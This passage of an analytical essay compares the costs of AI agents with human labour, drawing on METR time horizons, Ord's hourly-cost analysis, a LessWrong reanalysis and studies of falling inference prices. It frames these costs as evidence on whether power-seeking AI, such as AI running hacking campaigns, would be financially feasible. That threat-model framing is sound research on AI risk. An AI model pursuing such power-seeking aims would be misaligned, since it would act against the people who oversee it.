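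Without better data on the provider's margin, it is sensible to try a range. If the $4 price of an attempt in the earlier example includes a 60% margin, the attempt really costs $1.60, and each solved task costs $4 without checking or $41.50 with it. If the provider instead charges half its real cost, the attempt costs $8, and each solved task costs $20 without checking or $57.50 with it. Uncertainty about the margin therefore changes the cost per solved task fivefold without checking, but by less than 40% when each check costs $15. For work that people must review carefully, the success rate and the price of a review matter more than the provider's margin.

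The right figure also depends on the test of feasibility. A company deciding whether to use an agent this year should use the price it will pay, including discounts. Real cost matters more for the scale test, because a provider that loses money on each task loses more with every copy it runs, and must eventually raise its price or find someone to cover the loss. A developer that runs its own model pays no margin, but if customers would rent all of its chips, it gives up revenue on each chip it keeps for its own use.

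## Comparing AI costs with human costs as tasks get longer

Research programmes, hacking campaigns and most other work that brings power take people weeks or months. An agent that fixes small bugs for a few cents is therefore weak evidence that power-seeking AI would be financially feasible, unless its costs stay reasonable as tasks get longer. METR's 50% time horizon shows how quickly agents are becoming able to do longer tasks, but METR publishes it without the cost of running the agents.

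For a task at a model's horizon, the cost ratio is C / (w × t), where C is the AI's cost, t the hours a person needs and w the hourly wage. Its trend depends on whether C or t grows faster. If C doubles every four months and t every six, the ratio doubles every year, and agents eventually fail the labour test at their own horizon. If those rates are swapped, the ratio halves every year. Toby Ord and his critics agree that this is the right question, but they draw different answers from METR's data.

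### Ord's hourly cost

*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) analyses a chart that METR released with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart uses logarithmic axes to show how each model's time horizon grows with the amount that can be spent on a task. The line for people is nearly straight because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. The models' curves rise and then flatten.

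Ord used the chart to estimate an "hourly" cost, meaning the cost of a task at the horizon divided by the hours a person would need for it. If an agent spends $6 on a task that takes people two hours, its hourly cost is $3, even if it finishes in ten minutes. Dividing the hourly cost by a person's wage gives the cost ratio. His method has three steps:

1. Draw lines of constant hourly cost. A model with budget C and horizon h has an hourly cost of k when h = C/k. On logarithmic axes this becomes log h = log C − log k, a straight line with a slope of 1. Cheaper lines lie further to the left.
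2. Find the "sweet spot", the point where the leftmost of these lines touches the model's curve. The model's hourly cost is lowest there.
3. Find the saturation point, where the curve's slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot. From there, a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord admits that the choice of a tenth is somewhat arbitrary.

Suppose a model's horizon is 10 minutes with a budget of $1 per task, one hour with $4, 100 minutes with $20 and two hours with $200. Its hourly costs at those budgets are $6, $4, $12 and $100. Of these four budgets, $4 is the sweet spot because it has the lowest hourly cost. By $200 the model is past its saturation point, because the last tenfold increase in budget lengthened the horizon by only a fifth.

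Ord describes the sweet spot as the point where marginal returns start to diminish. Strictly, they start to diminish earlier. At the sweet spot, the extra length that one more dollar buys has fallen to the average for all the dollars before it. The difference doesn't affect his figures:

| Worker | Where on the curve | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | Cheapest point | $120 |
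| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | 1.5-hour tasks, its full horizon | $350 |

All the models cost less than a person at their sweet spots. Near the top of their curves, GPT-5 costs as much as a person and o3 costs almost three times as much. GPT-5 needs about $10 per task to reach a 45-minute horizon and $240 to reach two hours, so a horizon less than three times as long costs about 24 times as much.

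Ord found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at the saturation point. He called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, part of the trend in METR's horizons comes from spending that can't keep growing, and what is possible will diverge from what is economically feasible. He compared the leading results to Formula 1, which shows what cars can do regardless of price. Real-world use would lag further behind METR's trend over time, because people would have to wait for the price of each new capability to fall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), responding to a related argument of Ord's, argues that the cost of reaching a given capability falls fast.

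Ord was cautious about the data. He was puzzled that OpenAI's models had much higher hourly costs than models from Anthropic and xAI. METR had estimated the OpenAI figures from the costs of an older model, o1, and Ord thought the true figures might be several times lower, so he advised against relying heavily on the finding that o3 and GPT-5 cost as much as people. The chart covered few models, and some of their curves jumped at the end because the model didn't give its answer until the last moment. Ord also hadn't plotted hourly cost against release date or calculated a trend line. In later discussion of the essay, he said the data were enough to raise the question but not to answer it.

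The missing plot against release date matters because the claim is about change over time. METR added o3 to its results in April 2025 and Grok 4 in July, according to its update log. On Ord's figures, Grok 4 was 100 times cheaper per hour at its sweet spot. Neither this comparison of two models nor a correlation between horizon and cost across a handful of models from different companies establishes a trend over time.

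### Larger tasks and a larger share of human cost

In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, separates two reasons why the AI cost per task can rise. Models may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, or the models may be getting more expensive relative to a person doing the same task.

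Suppose last year's agent did one-hour tasks for $5 each, and a person costs $120 an hour. If this year's agent does eight-hour tasks for $40 each, its cost per task has risen eightfold but is still about 4% of the human cost. If it does them for $480 each, its cost has risen to 50% of the human cost. Greenblatt would count only the second case as inference scaling.

Cost limits how long developers can continue only the second kind of progress. A ratio of 4% can rise 25-fold before the agent costs as much as a person. If each new model doubled the ratio, the fifth would cost more than a person.

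Greenblatt expects a model's costs to rise roughly in proportion to task length up to some point, as a person's do, and faster after that. He suggests, for example, that in fields where answers are easy to check, each eightfold increase in computing might double the model's horizon. Each doubling would then multiply the model's cost as a share of a person's by four, taking it from 3% to 12%, 48% and 192%. At that rate, a buyer could extend the horizon nearly sixfold before a person became cheaper.

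In this view, a better model mainly extends the range of task lengths over which cost rises with length. Greenblatt illustrated this with invented data, and said only that he suspected most progress in 2025 was of this kind. He allowed for exceptions, such as the advances behind gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Research from the UK's AI Security Institute, quoted by METR, gives his view some support. It found that the gains between generations of models come mainly from "greater task reach and reliability rather than improved efficiency". However, that finding is about tokens and doesn't compare AI costs with human costs.

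Ord's measure already accounts for the distinction that Greenblatt presents as a disagreement with him. Ord divides the cost of a task by the time a person needs to do it, so the hourly cost doesn't rise merely because tasks get longer. He himself notes that if tasks become three times longer each year and cost three times more, AI stays at the same multiple of human cost. The distinction is a better answer to people who look only at rising total costs. Answering Ord required calculating the ratio of AI cost to human cost from METR's runs.

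### The LessWrong reanalysis

A reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026 compares AI costs with human costs as tasks get longer, and credits Greenblatt with the ideas that inspired it. It defines the cost ratio as the average inference cost of a successful run divided by the human cost of the same task. Unlike the cost per solved task, this leaves out the money spent on failed runs.

The author estimated each run's cost by multiplying the token count in METR's public data by the average of the model's input and output prices on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models. For each model, the author then found the median ratio among successful runs on tasks from about 20% shorter to 30% longer than the model's 50% time horizon.

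For recent leading models, the ratio of AI cost to human cost was about 3%, and it did not trend upward as time horizons grew from minutes to hours. At that ratio, a task that takes a $120-an-hour engineer two hours would cost $7.20 with AI. Choosing a narrower or wider band of tasks made little difference. At the 80% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five, the ratio also stayed below 1 and did not rise, although o1 and o1-preview were notably expensive.

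A few very expensive successes on long tasks could still have been raising the horizons. To check this, the author compared the cost ratios of successful runs on tasks of different lengths. The ratios were no higher on longer tasks, and if anything were lower. The author warns against concluding that models are more efficient on longer tasks, since they solve few of the longest ones, and probably only those that happen to be cheap for them.

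The third test puts a limit on spending. The "affordable" 50% horizon is the longest task for which

chance of success × chance that a success costs less than the cap ≥ 50%.

Suppose a model solves 70% of one-hour tasks and 80% of those successes cost less than the cap. It then solves 56% of one-hour tasks affordably. If it solves half of two-hour tasks and 90% of those successes cost less than the cap, it solves 45% of two-hour tasks affordably, so its affordable horizon is between one and two hours.

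With no cap on spending, the horizons of models since 2024 doubled about every three months. The doubling time stayed between 3.0 and 3.3 months when the author capped spending at a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of human cost. The tightest cap is $7.50 for the two-hour task. Some models did not meet the stricter caps, but enough of the newest ones did to continue the trend.

This result is relevant to Ord's prediction of a widening gap. If a cap halves the horizon, and capped and uncapped horizons both double every three months, affordable AI stays about three months behind the best AI. That delay would hardly matter to a forecast for 2070.

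### The price of a four-hour task

The two analyses reach such different costs partly because the budget on METR's chart is the most a model may spend on any one task, and many successful runs cost far less. METR ran each model with a fixed token budget, then calculated what its horizon would have been at each lower level of spending by counting every run unfinished at that level as a failure.

The horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of all lengths, so successes on tasks much longer than the horizon raise it. In the reanalysis's data, GPT-5's horizon rose from about two hours to 3.5 hours as the spending cap rose above $10, and successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours accounted for most of the increase. The horizon reaches its maximum only if the budget covers those longer tasks. Ord's calculation can therefore divide the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours.

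For example, suppose a model always costs $5 per hour of human work, so a four-hour task costs $20. If the model needs some successes at that length to reach a horizon of 1.6 hours, it needs a cap of $20. Dividing $20 by 1.6 gives $12.50 an hour, two and a half times the true cost. Uneven costs make the error larger. If some of the four-hour successes that the horizon depends on cost $100, the same method gives $62.50 an hour.

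GPT-5's median cost for a successful run on one- to two-hour tasks was $1.29, while Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Across all the models, his method gives hourly costs of $5 to $59 when applied to the reanalysis's data, which is 9 to 64 times the median for successful runs near the horizon. An error that varies this much between models could create a false trend or hide a real one.

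Differences in price also explain part of the disagreement. GPT-5 needs about $240 per task to reach a two-hour horizon on the chart Ord used, but roughly $10 in the reanalysis. Both figures are caps, so dividing a cap by a horizon can't account for the difference between them. Some of it may come from METR's later revision of its tasks, but the most likely cause is that GPT-5's tokens were priced from o1's costs. The reanalysis also argues that the upward trend in Ord's data depends largely on GPT-5 and o3, the two models priced this way.

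One could defend Ord's use of the cap by noting that failed runs often spend all of it. Suppose half of GPT-5's attempts at a 90-minute task succeed at $1.29 each, and every failure uses up a $10 cap. A solved task then costs about $11.30, or 6% of the $180 an engineer would charge. With a $240 cap, GPT-5 would cost more than the engineer. Whether it passes the labour test therefore depends more on token prices than on how one treats the cap.

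### How wrong could 3% be?

The 3% figure comes from successful runs. Near a model's 50% horizon, about half of runs fail, and the successes are probably concentrated on tasks that are unusually easy and cheap for the model. Turning the failures into successes might have cost far more, or been impossible at any price. The author acknowledges this and relies more on the trend than on the 3% figure itself. Counting only successes would hide a rising trend only if this selection effect had become stronger with newer models. When the author included failed runs, costs rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which spend heavily even when they fail, and barely changed for most other models.

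The token prices are approximate. Averaging the input and output prices assumes that a run has equal numbers of each kind of token, but most of the tokens agents use are input. If input costs $1 per million tokens and output $5, the average is $3, but a run with nine input tokens for each output token costs $1.40 per million. OpenRouter's prices can also differ from the developer's own, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet they were twice as high. Both errors overstate the cost of AI. The author checked the method against the few runs for which METR had recorded exact costs and found it reasonable. For some old models, the author had to substitute a related model's price, much as METR had done for GPT-5.

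METR also gave different models different scaffolds, which affects how many tokens they use. This could create a false trend only if the scaffolds changed costs several-fold in a consistent direction over time. That is possible, since a better scaffold can reduce how much a model rereads, and nobody has published runs of all these models on a single scaffold to check.

Errors in the human times also affect the cost ratio. METR's suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR (2026) measured how long people take on only five of them. Most of the dispute is about tasks of one to four hours, and the suite METR used in 2025 had only 14 of these, according to *How to game the METR plot*. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would change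 the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

An error of that size in the human times would put the cost ratio between 1.3% and 7%. METR's averages also leave out people's failed attempts, so they understate the cost of a human success and make the ratio too high.

Together, these errors would have to amount to a factor of 33 before the AI cost as much as a person. If failures double the AI's cost, the human times are 2.3 times too long, and the employer can hire engineers at half the assumed wage, the AI costs 28% as much as a person.

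Checking the AI's work could add more than any of these. If an engineer spends 15 minutes reviewing each attempt at the two-hour task, and half the attempts fail, the reviews cost $60 per solved task and the AI costs $14.40. The total is 31% of the human cost, compared with 6% for the AI alone. Neither Ord nor the reanalysis includes this expense. The cost of checking doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to task length, since automatic tests can check some very long software tasks, but reviewing a research project might take days.

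Retrying can become too expensive on tasks much longer than the model's horizon, even when costs at the horizon are low. For a task eight times as long as the horizon, each attempt might still cost 3% of a person's pay. If the chance of success falls off gently, as 1/(1 + t/h), where t is the task's length and h is the horizon, one attempt in nine succeeds and a solved task costs 27% of the human price. If the chance instead halves each time the task grows by one horizon length, one attempt in 256 succeeds and the AI costs almost eight times as much as a person. Retrying may be affordable for tasks a few times longer than the horizon, but a project that takes people months will generally need a model with a similarly long horizon.

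### Cost data on newer models

In July 2026, METR (2026) published a direct comparison of costs, which introduced the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. Unlike the time horizon, the expenditure horizon includes the cost of experiments.

METR compared AI and human costs on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. To estimate the human cost of further progress, METR interviewed two leading contributors and used a language model to estimate the effort behind past improvements. Together, the interviews and the model's estimates suggested that each 1% gain in speed takes about 16 hours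 of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve a recent record over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that could be reproduced on retesting. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a final gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth keeping.

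The curves have the shape Ord described. People would have charged about $3,750 for Opus 4.8's gain, so if the run used its whole budget, the agent cost about 2.7 times as much as people would have. At $3,300, the agent had achieved about as much as people would have for the same money. Spending roughly $6,700 more on the agent increased speed by less than 0.2%, while spending that amount on human work would have increased it by about 2.7%.

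METR notes that the best policy is to pay for the agent until another dollar would achieve more with a person, and then switch. A buyer who does this benefits from the cheaper part of a model's curve without paying the high hourly costs at the far end. The cheaper part also seems to be growing, since the older models had an expenditure horizon of zero and the newer ones reached thousands of dollars.

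These amounts are rough. Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon would fall to $120 if a 1% gain cost people $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if it cost them $10,000. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, partly because the agents had constant access to 32 chips and used them wastefully. A count of tokens alone, like the one in the reanalysis, would have left out most of the cost. METR thinks a more economical set-up would lower the cost without greatly changing the largest gain the agents could achieve.

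The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which had all appeared by late July. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because it did well on a budget version of the same speedrun. Comparing models with humans becomes harder as the models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

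*AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can work for a requested length of time, ran three newer models at maximum reasoning effort, 666 times each. At list prices, the average run cost about $4.50 for OpenAI's Sol, $13.50 for Fable 5.1 and $18 for OpenAI's Astra. The study doesn't compare these costs with people's pay, but $18 buys nine minutes of a $120-an-hour engineer's time. If the average Astra run replaces more than nine minutes of that engineer's work, after allowing for failures and checking, it passes the labour test.

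The evidence on the trend favours the reanalysis, which uses more models and better prices than Ord could. METR's later experiment also shows no sign that agents are becoming less competitive with people with each generation. Ord is right that a single model becomes very expensive when a buyer pushes it to its limit, and a capability may well be expensive when it first appears. Ord commented on a draft of the reanalysis, but that doesn't mean he accepts its conclusion.

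His forecast that real-world use would fall further behind METR's trend may still come true for a different reason. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates on METR's scale with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real-world horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap was growing. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work. If that is the cause, cheaper tokens will do little to close it.

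## Measuring how fast a fixed level of performance gets cheaper

Comparing each new model with a person shows what a capability costs when it first appears, but that capability usually gets much cheaper afterwards. If the first AI that can run a hacking campaign costs $1 million per campaign, the financial clause may depend on whether the same work costs $900,000 or $900 three years later.

Researchers track the fixed-performance price, which is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given benchmark score. On science and mathematics tests, this price has recently fallen about 5- to 20-fold a year. There is far less evidence on long agentic tasks, where the price is probably falling more slowly.

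### The cheapest model at each date

The usual method has four steps:

1. Choose a benchmark and a score, such as 75% on GPQA-Diamond, the set of very hard science questions.
2. Work out what each tested model costs per question by multiplying the tokens it used by their prices.
3. For each date, set aside the models that score below 75% or were not yet on sale, and record the cheapest of the rest.
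4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that price, log P = a − bt, with t in years. The price then falls by a factor of e^b each year.

The result can differ greatly from the trend in token prices or in the price of the best model. Three invented models show how:

| Model | Release | Score | Tokens per question | Price per million tokens | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January | 76% | 100,000 | $10 | $1.00 |
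| B | July | 85% | 100,000 | $15 | $1.50 |
| C | Next January | 77% | 20,000 | $5 | $0.10 |

Model B doesn't change the lowest price of a 75% score, because Model A is still cheaper. Model C cuts that price to a tenth. Over the same year, the lowest price per token only halves, and the cost of using the best model rises by 50%.

Gundlach and colleagues found a similar divergence in real data. The cost of running the best available model on science, mathematics and software benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while the cost of reaching any given score fell. The best models tend to be larger and reason for longer. On GPQA-Diamond, scores improved about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of running the test constant.

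The average price buyers pay also depends on which models they choose. Data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, show that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 by early September (Fortune, 2026). From early August to September, the share of usage going to frontier models dropped from about 53% to 45%. Switching from frontier models to cheaper ones lowers the average even if every model's price stays the same.

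### Estimates of the annual decline

Early estimates tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that reached a given score. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* quotes one from Stanford's AI Index, in which the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. That is a fall of about 19-fold a year.

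In 2025, Epoch AI applied the method to six benchmarks and found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA-Diamond fell 40-fold a year. The cheapest model that could match it cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024.

The 900-fold annual figure is extrapolated from only seven months of data. In May 2024, GPT-4o scored 53% on GPQA-Diamond at $7.50 per million tokens. By December, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 achieved the same score at $0.12. Epoch AI fitted a line to the four models in this series, and it shows the price falling about 53-fold in those seven months, or roughly 900-fold over a full year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

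Per-token estimates also miss changes in how many tokens a model needs. Gundlach and colleagues therefore priced whole benchmark runs, using data from April 2024 to November 2025. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, and fitted

log(benchmark price) = β₀ + β₁ × (score) + β₂ × (time),

with the score on a logistic scale. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price for models with the same score. Prices fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond and 11.7-fold on a set of practice problems for the AIME mathematics contest. The 90% confidence intervals were wide, at 2.4 to 11.5 and 5.3 to 25.9. When the researchers included models that were never the best value, the declines were slower, at 3.8-fold and 7-fold.

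The largest recent study is by Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, written with Luke Emberson for Epoch AI. It covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each score, the researchers looked for the cheapest route across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise the results:

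| What they measured | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 47% | 13-fold |
| Games | 39–43% | 7- to 10-fold |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold |
| Any score, when a model first reaches it | 66% | 75-fold |
| Any score, two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold |

Less detailed evidence suggests that prices have fallen at the average rate since late 2021. The price of DNA sequencing fell about a quarter as fast.

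The study's best-known example is atypical. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA-Diamond for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for 0.04 cents. The price fell 725-fold, or roughly 80-fold a year, which is about six times the average rate.

### The slowdown after a score is first reached

The last two rows of the table matter most when applying these rates to a new capability. A price that fell 75-fold a year would fall about 5,600-fold in two years. If the quarterly rate of decline instead slows steadily from 66% to 32% over those two years, the price falls about 350-fold. That is more than the 169-fold fall implied by the average rate, but most of it happens in the first year.

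Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. The first model to reach a score is also often its company's largest, and a smaller version may follow within months. After a few years, dozens of models have reached that score, and each new one has less room to undercut the cheapest.

Gundlach and colleagues found a related pattern when they grouped models by score. Prices fell about 31-fold a year for the highest scores on GPQA-Diamond but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Most high scores are recent, so this may reflect the same slowdown. It could also mean that some cost-cutting techniques work better on more capable models. If only the age of a capability matters, the price of running an APS system should fall fastest in its first year or two and then more slowly.

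### Why the price falls

Gundlach and colleagues split the decline into three parts. They took the fall in open-weight prices as a baseline and attributed any faster fall among all models to shrinking profit margins. They then removed the effect of cheaper chips, using an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing drops 30% a year. They attributed the remainder to better algorithms. The yearly factors multiply, apart from rounding:

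| Cause | GPQA-Diamond | AIME practice problems |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Cheaper chips | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Shrinking margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

"Algorithms" here means everything that reduces the computing needed for a task, including better training data. The estimate of about threefold a year is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA-Diamond. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, needed a similar rate to model whether AI research could accelerate itself, and found that existing estimates differed by a factor of ten.

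A large part of the algorithmic gain comes from smaller models. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate the answers and reasoning of a large one. The small model needs less computation to generate each token. Many developers also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model works on each token. Gundlach and colleagues found that open mixture-of-experts models often gave the best value at moderate and high scores, although these models also tend to be newer and may have other advantages.

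Some of these savings come from spending more to build the model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* notes that companies train their models on more data than would be efficient if they cared only about training costs. The extra training lets a smaller, cheaper-to-run model reach the same ability. In the terms used earlier, companies raise B to lower r. This makes sense for a company that expects billions of requests, but a secret state project that plans to run only a few copies would have less reason to do it.

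Models can also reach an answer with less reasoning. Anthropic, for example, made Claude's reasoning much shorter between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Better serving software cuts the cost of each token further. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them at once, which is faster than writing them one by one. Other techniques compress the intermediate results that a model stores while it works, or manage the memory that holds them more efficiently, so more users can share the same chip.

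Competition shrinks margins, pushing prices towards these lower costs. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks in the summer of 2026. Shrinking margins accounted for more than a third of the price decline on the AIME practice problems, measured in logarithms. That part of the decline can't continue once the margins are gone.

### Denain's reply to Ord

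Ord's analysis of hourly costs suggested that AI was getting more expensive relative to people. Ord also argued that inference scaling creates a lasting burden, because inference costs recur with every task. In February 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied that the burden is real but temporary, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly. Ord's hourly-cost analysis included only models that were among the best when they came out, so it couldn't show how cheaply a later model might do the same work.

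Denain's main example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini at its high reasoning setting needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 at its low setting got the same score with about 5 million. Each token from GPT-5.2 cost roughly three times as much, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. An index of token prices would have risen over the same period. Denain put the overall trend at "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold a year.

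Ord and Denain also disagree about reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding its successful attempts. Ord argued that it works mainly by helping models use longer outputs, so each new capability raises the cost of running the model. Using charts OpenAI published with o1, he estimated that matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Denain agreed that longer outputs explain much of the gain but thought the 10,000 estimate was weak. The charts had few data points and no numbers on the horizontal axis, and a better training method can more than double the gain from each increase in training.

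Denain also has doubts about his own side of the argument. Models below some minimum size may be unable to act as good general agents, however well developers distil them. Heavily distilled models also seem to fail more easily on unfamiliar problems. They do unusually well on benchmarks, so part of the measured fall in price may not carry over to other work.

Ord and Denain can both be right, since Ord describes the newest models and Denain describes a fixed level of ability. The cost of the best performance can keep rising while the cost of matching last year's best falls. Once an APS system exists, Denain's measure fits Carlsmith's premise better, because advanced capability is judged against the best humans, and that standard doesn't rise as models improve. Until then, Ord's concern is more relevant, because the first APS system would probably be one of the most expensive models of its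 time.

### Contaminated benchmarks

If a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data, the model's score overstates its ability. This can make prices seem to fall when nothing useful has become cheaper. A small model that has memorised enough answers will pass the 75% mark at a tiny fraction of the cost of the large model that first reached it legitimately. Newer models are more likely to have this problem because test questions spread across the internet over time.

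In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tested how much contamination could matter. Zhu combined 4,605 scores from 64 benchmarks into a single measure of capability and estimated that list prices per token for models of equal capability fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Zhu used ten older benchmarks to link generations of models. Of the nine that Zhu could test, six showed signs consistent with contamination.

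Dropping those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it changed the estimated distances between them, which changed the estimated price trend. In Zhu's main analysis, the annual price decline went from 40% to 29%, a difference that could be due to chance. With two other ways of handling measurement error, it went from 53% to 30% and from 59% to 32%. In these last two results, the decline was less than half as fast on a logarithmic scale. If contamination had the same effect on Epoch AI's figure of 13-fold a year, the corrected figure would be about 3.6-fold or less. Zhu's method is different enough from Epoch AI's that this is only a rough indication of how large the problem could be.

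Even with all ten benchmarks, Zhu found a decline of 40% a year, a factor of only 1.7, which is far slower than Epoch AI's. Zhu averaged over the whole market, whereas Epoch AI followed the cheapest model, which could partly explain the gap. But prices per token fell only 37% and 57% a year when Zhu looked at just the cheapest models above two levels of capability. Models could already reach both levels in January 2025, so the fastest part of the decline may have been over.

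A more important difference is that Zhu's main index measures the price per token, regardless of how many tokens a task requires, so it would have missed all the savings in Denain's FrontierMath example. Zhu also estimated the price per completed task, but found no clear rise or fall. Those estimates relied on token counts from a single period in the summer of 2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so they neither confirm nor contradict the 13-fold figure.

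Zhu's results show an irregular decline. Half of it came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The prices of models already on sale barely moved, and the index didn't fall between January and July 2026. A rate based on a year or two of data can therefore depend on whether that period includes one or two important releases.

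### Prices below cost

Nils Lehr, a reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article, asked how the figures would change if they included AI companies' losses. Investors may be covering part of the cost, in which case the price could fall without any improvement in technology.

A constant subsidy wouldn't affect the measured rate. If companies always charge half of what inference costs them, prices and costs fall at the same rate. To exaggerate the fall in costs, the subsidy would have to keep growing. For a fivefold yearly fall in costs to look like a 13-fold yearly fall for two years, companies that began by charging the full cost would have to end up charging 15% of it. Few could do that for long on a large volume of sales.

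Prices for open-weight models probably stay close to cost, so they give a more direct check. Gundlach and colleagues found that these prices fell 4.6- to 4.7-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond and the AIME practice problems. Subsidies and shrinking margins could therefore explain much of the difference between a fivefold and a 13-fold decline, but probably not the fivefold decline itself.

### Work that people have to check

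Another commenter on the article expected the price of reaching a benchmark score to fall much faster than the cost of completing open-ended work, which includes retries, software and the person who approves the result.

The formula for the cost per solved task, (c + v)/p, supports this. The agent in the earlier example costs $4 per attempt, or $47.50 per solved task including an engineer's checks. If the cost per attempt falls 13-fold in a year, to $0.31, and nothing else changes, the cost per solved task falls to $38.27, a drop of only 19% compared with 92% for the cost per attempt. A second 13-fold fall the next year would save another 71 cents per solved task.

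Cheaper inference can still help indirectly. A buyer could spend the savings on a better model, and raising the success rate from 40% to 80% would halve the remaining cost. The buyer could also pay for a second AI to do some of the checking. How fast the total cost falls depends on how much checking people are willing to hand over to AI. The need for checking might limit power-seeking AI less than it limits a law firm, since someone running a hacking campaign can see whether the break-in worked.

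Research has a similar problem because experiments can cost far more than tokens, as they did in most runs of METR's speedrun test. A project might spend $200 on tokens and $800 on chips for experiments. If, a year later, tokens for the same work are 13 times cheaper and chips are 30% cheaper, the project will cost $575, making it 1.7 times cheaper. The cost would fall further if the agent also learned to run fewer experiments.

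### A rate for long agentic tasks

The science questions and mathematics problems in these studies don't resemble a project that takes a person weeks. The closest published estimate is for the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, though many of those take a professional less than an hour. Gundlach and colleagues estimated from only 13 data points that prices fell 4.7-fold a year. The 90% interval runs from a 32-fold annual fall to a rise of nearly 50%, so the data are consistent with no decline. The estimate dropped to 1.6-fold when they included models that weren't the best value.

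CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a post by a software consultancy, found a much faster decline in data from Artificial Analysis. A level of performance that cost $1.22 per task in February 2026 cost $0.022 in August, a 56-fold fall in under six months. Agentic tasks make up 34% of the index used to measure performance, and the rest is coding, science and general ability. A model could therefore match an older one's overall score while doing worse at agentic work. The six months also covered what is usually the steepest part of the cost decline for a recently reached level of performance.

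The cost of a fixed level of performance may fall more slowly on long tasks. Distillation makes small models cheap, but MIRI reports that larger models gain more from each extra token on harder and longer tasks, while smaller ones gain more on easier tasks. If long projects require large models, buyers can't save as much by switching to small ones. Denain's concern about a minimum size for capable agents is another reason to expect a slower fall. But agents spend much of their budget rereading their own work, and better scaffolding or cheaper storage could reduce that cost without a smaller model.

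A direct measurement would fix a 50% time horizon, such as eight hours, and track the cost of the cheapest model with that horizon over time. No published series appears to do this. METR proposed its expenditure horizon only in July 2026 and has applied it to a single project, which is too little to show a trend.

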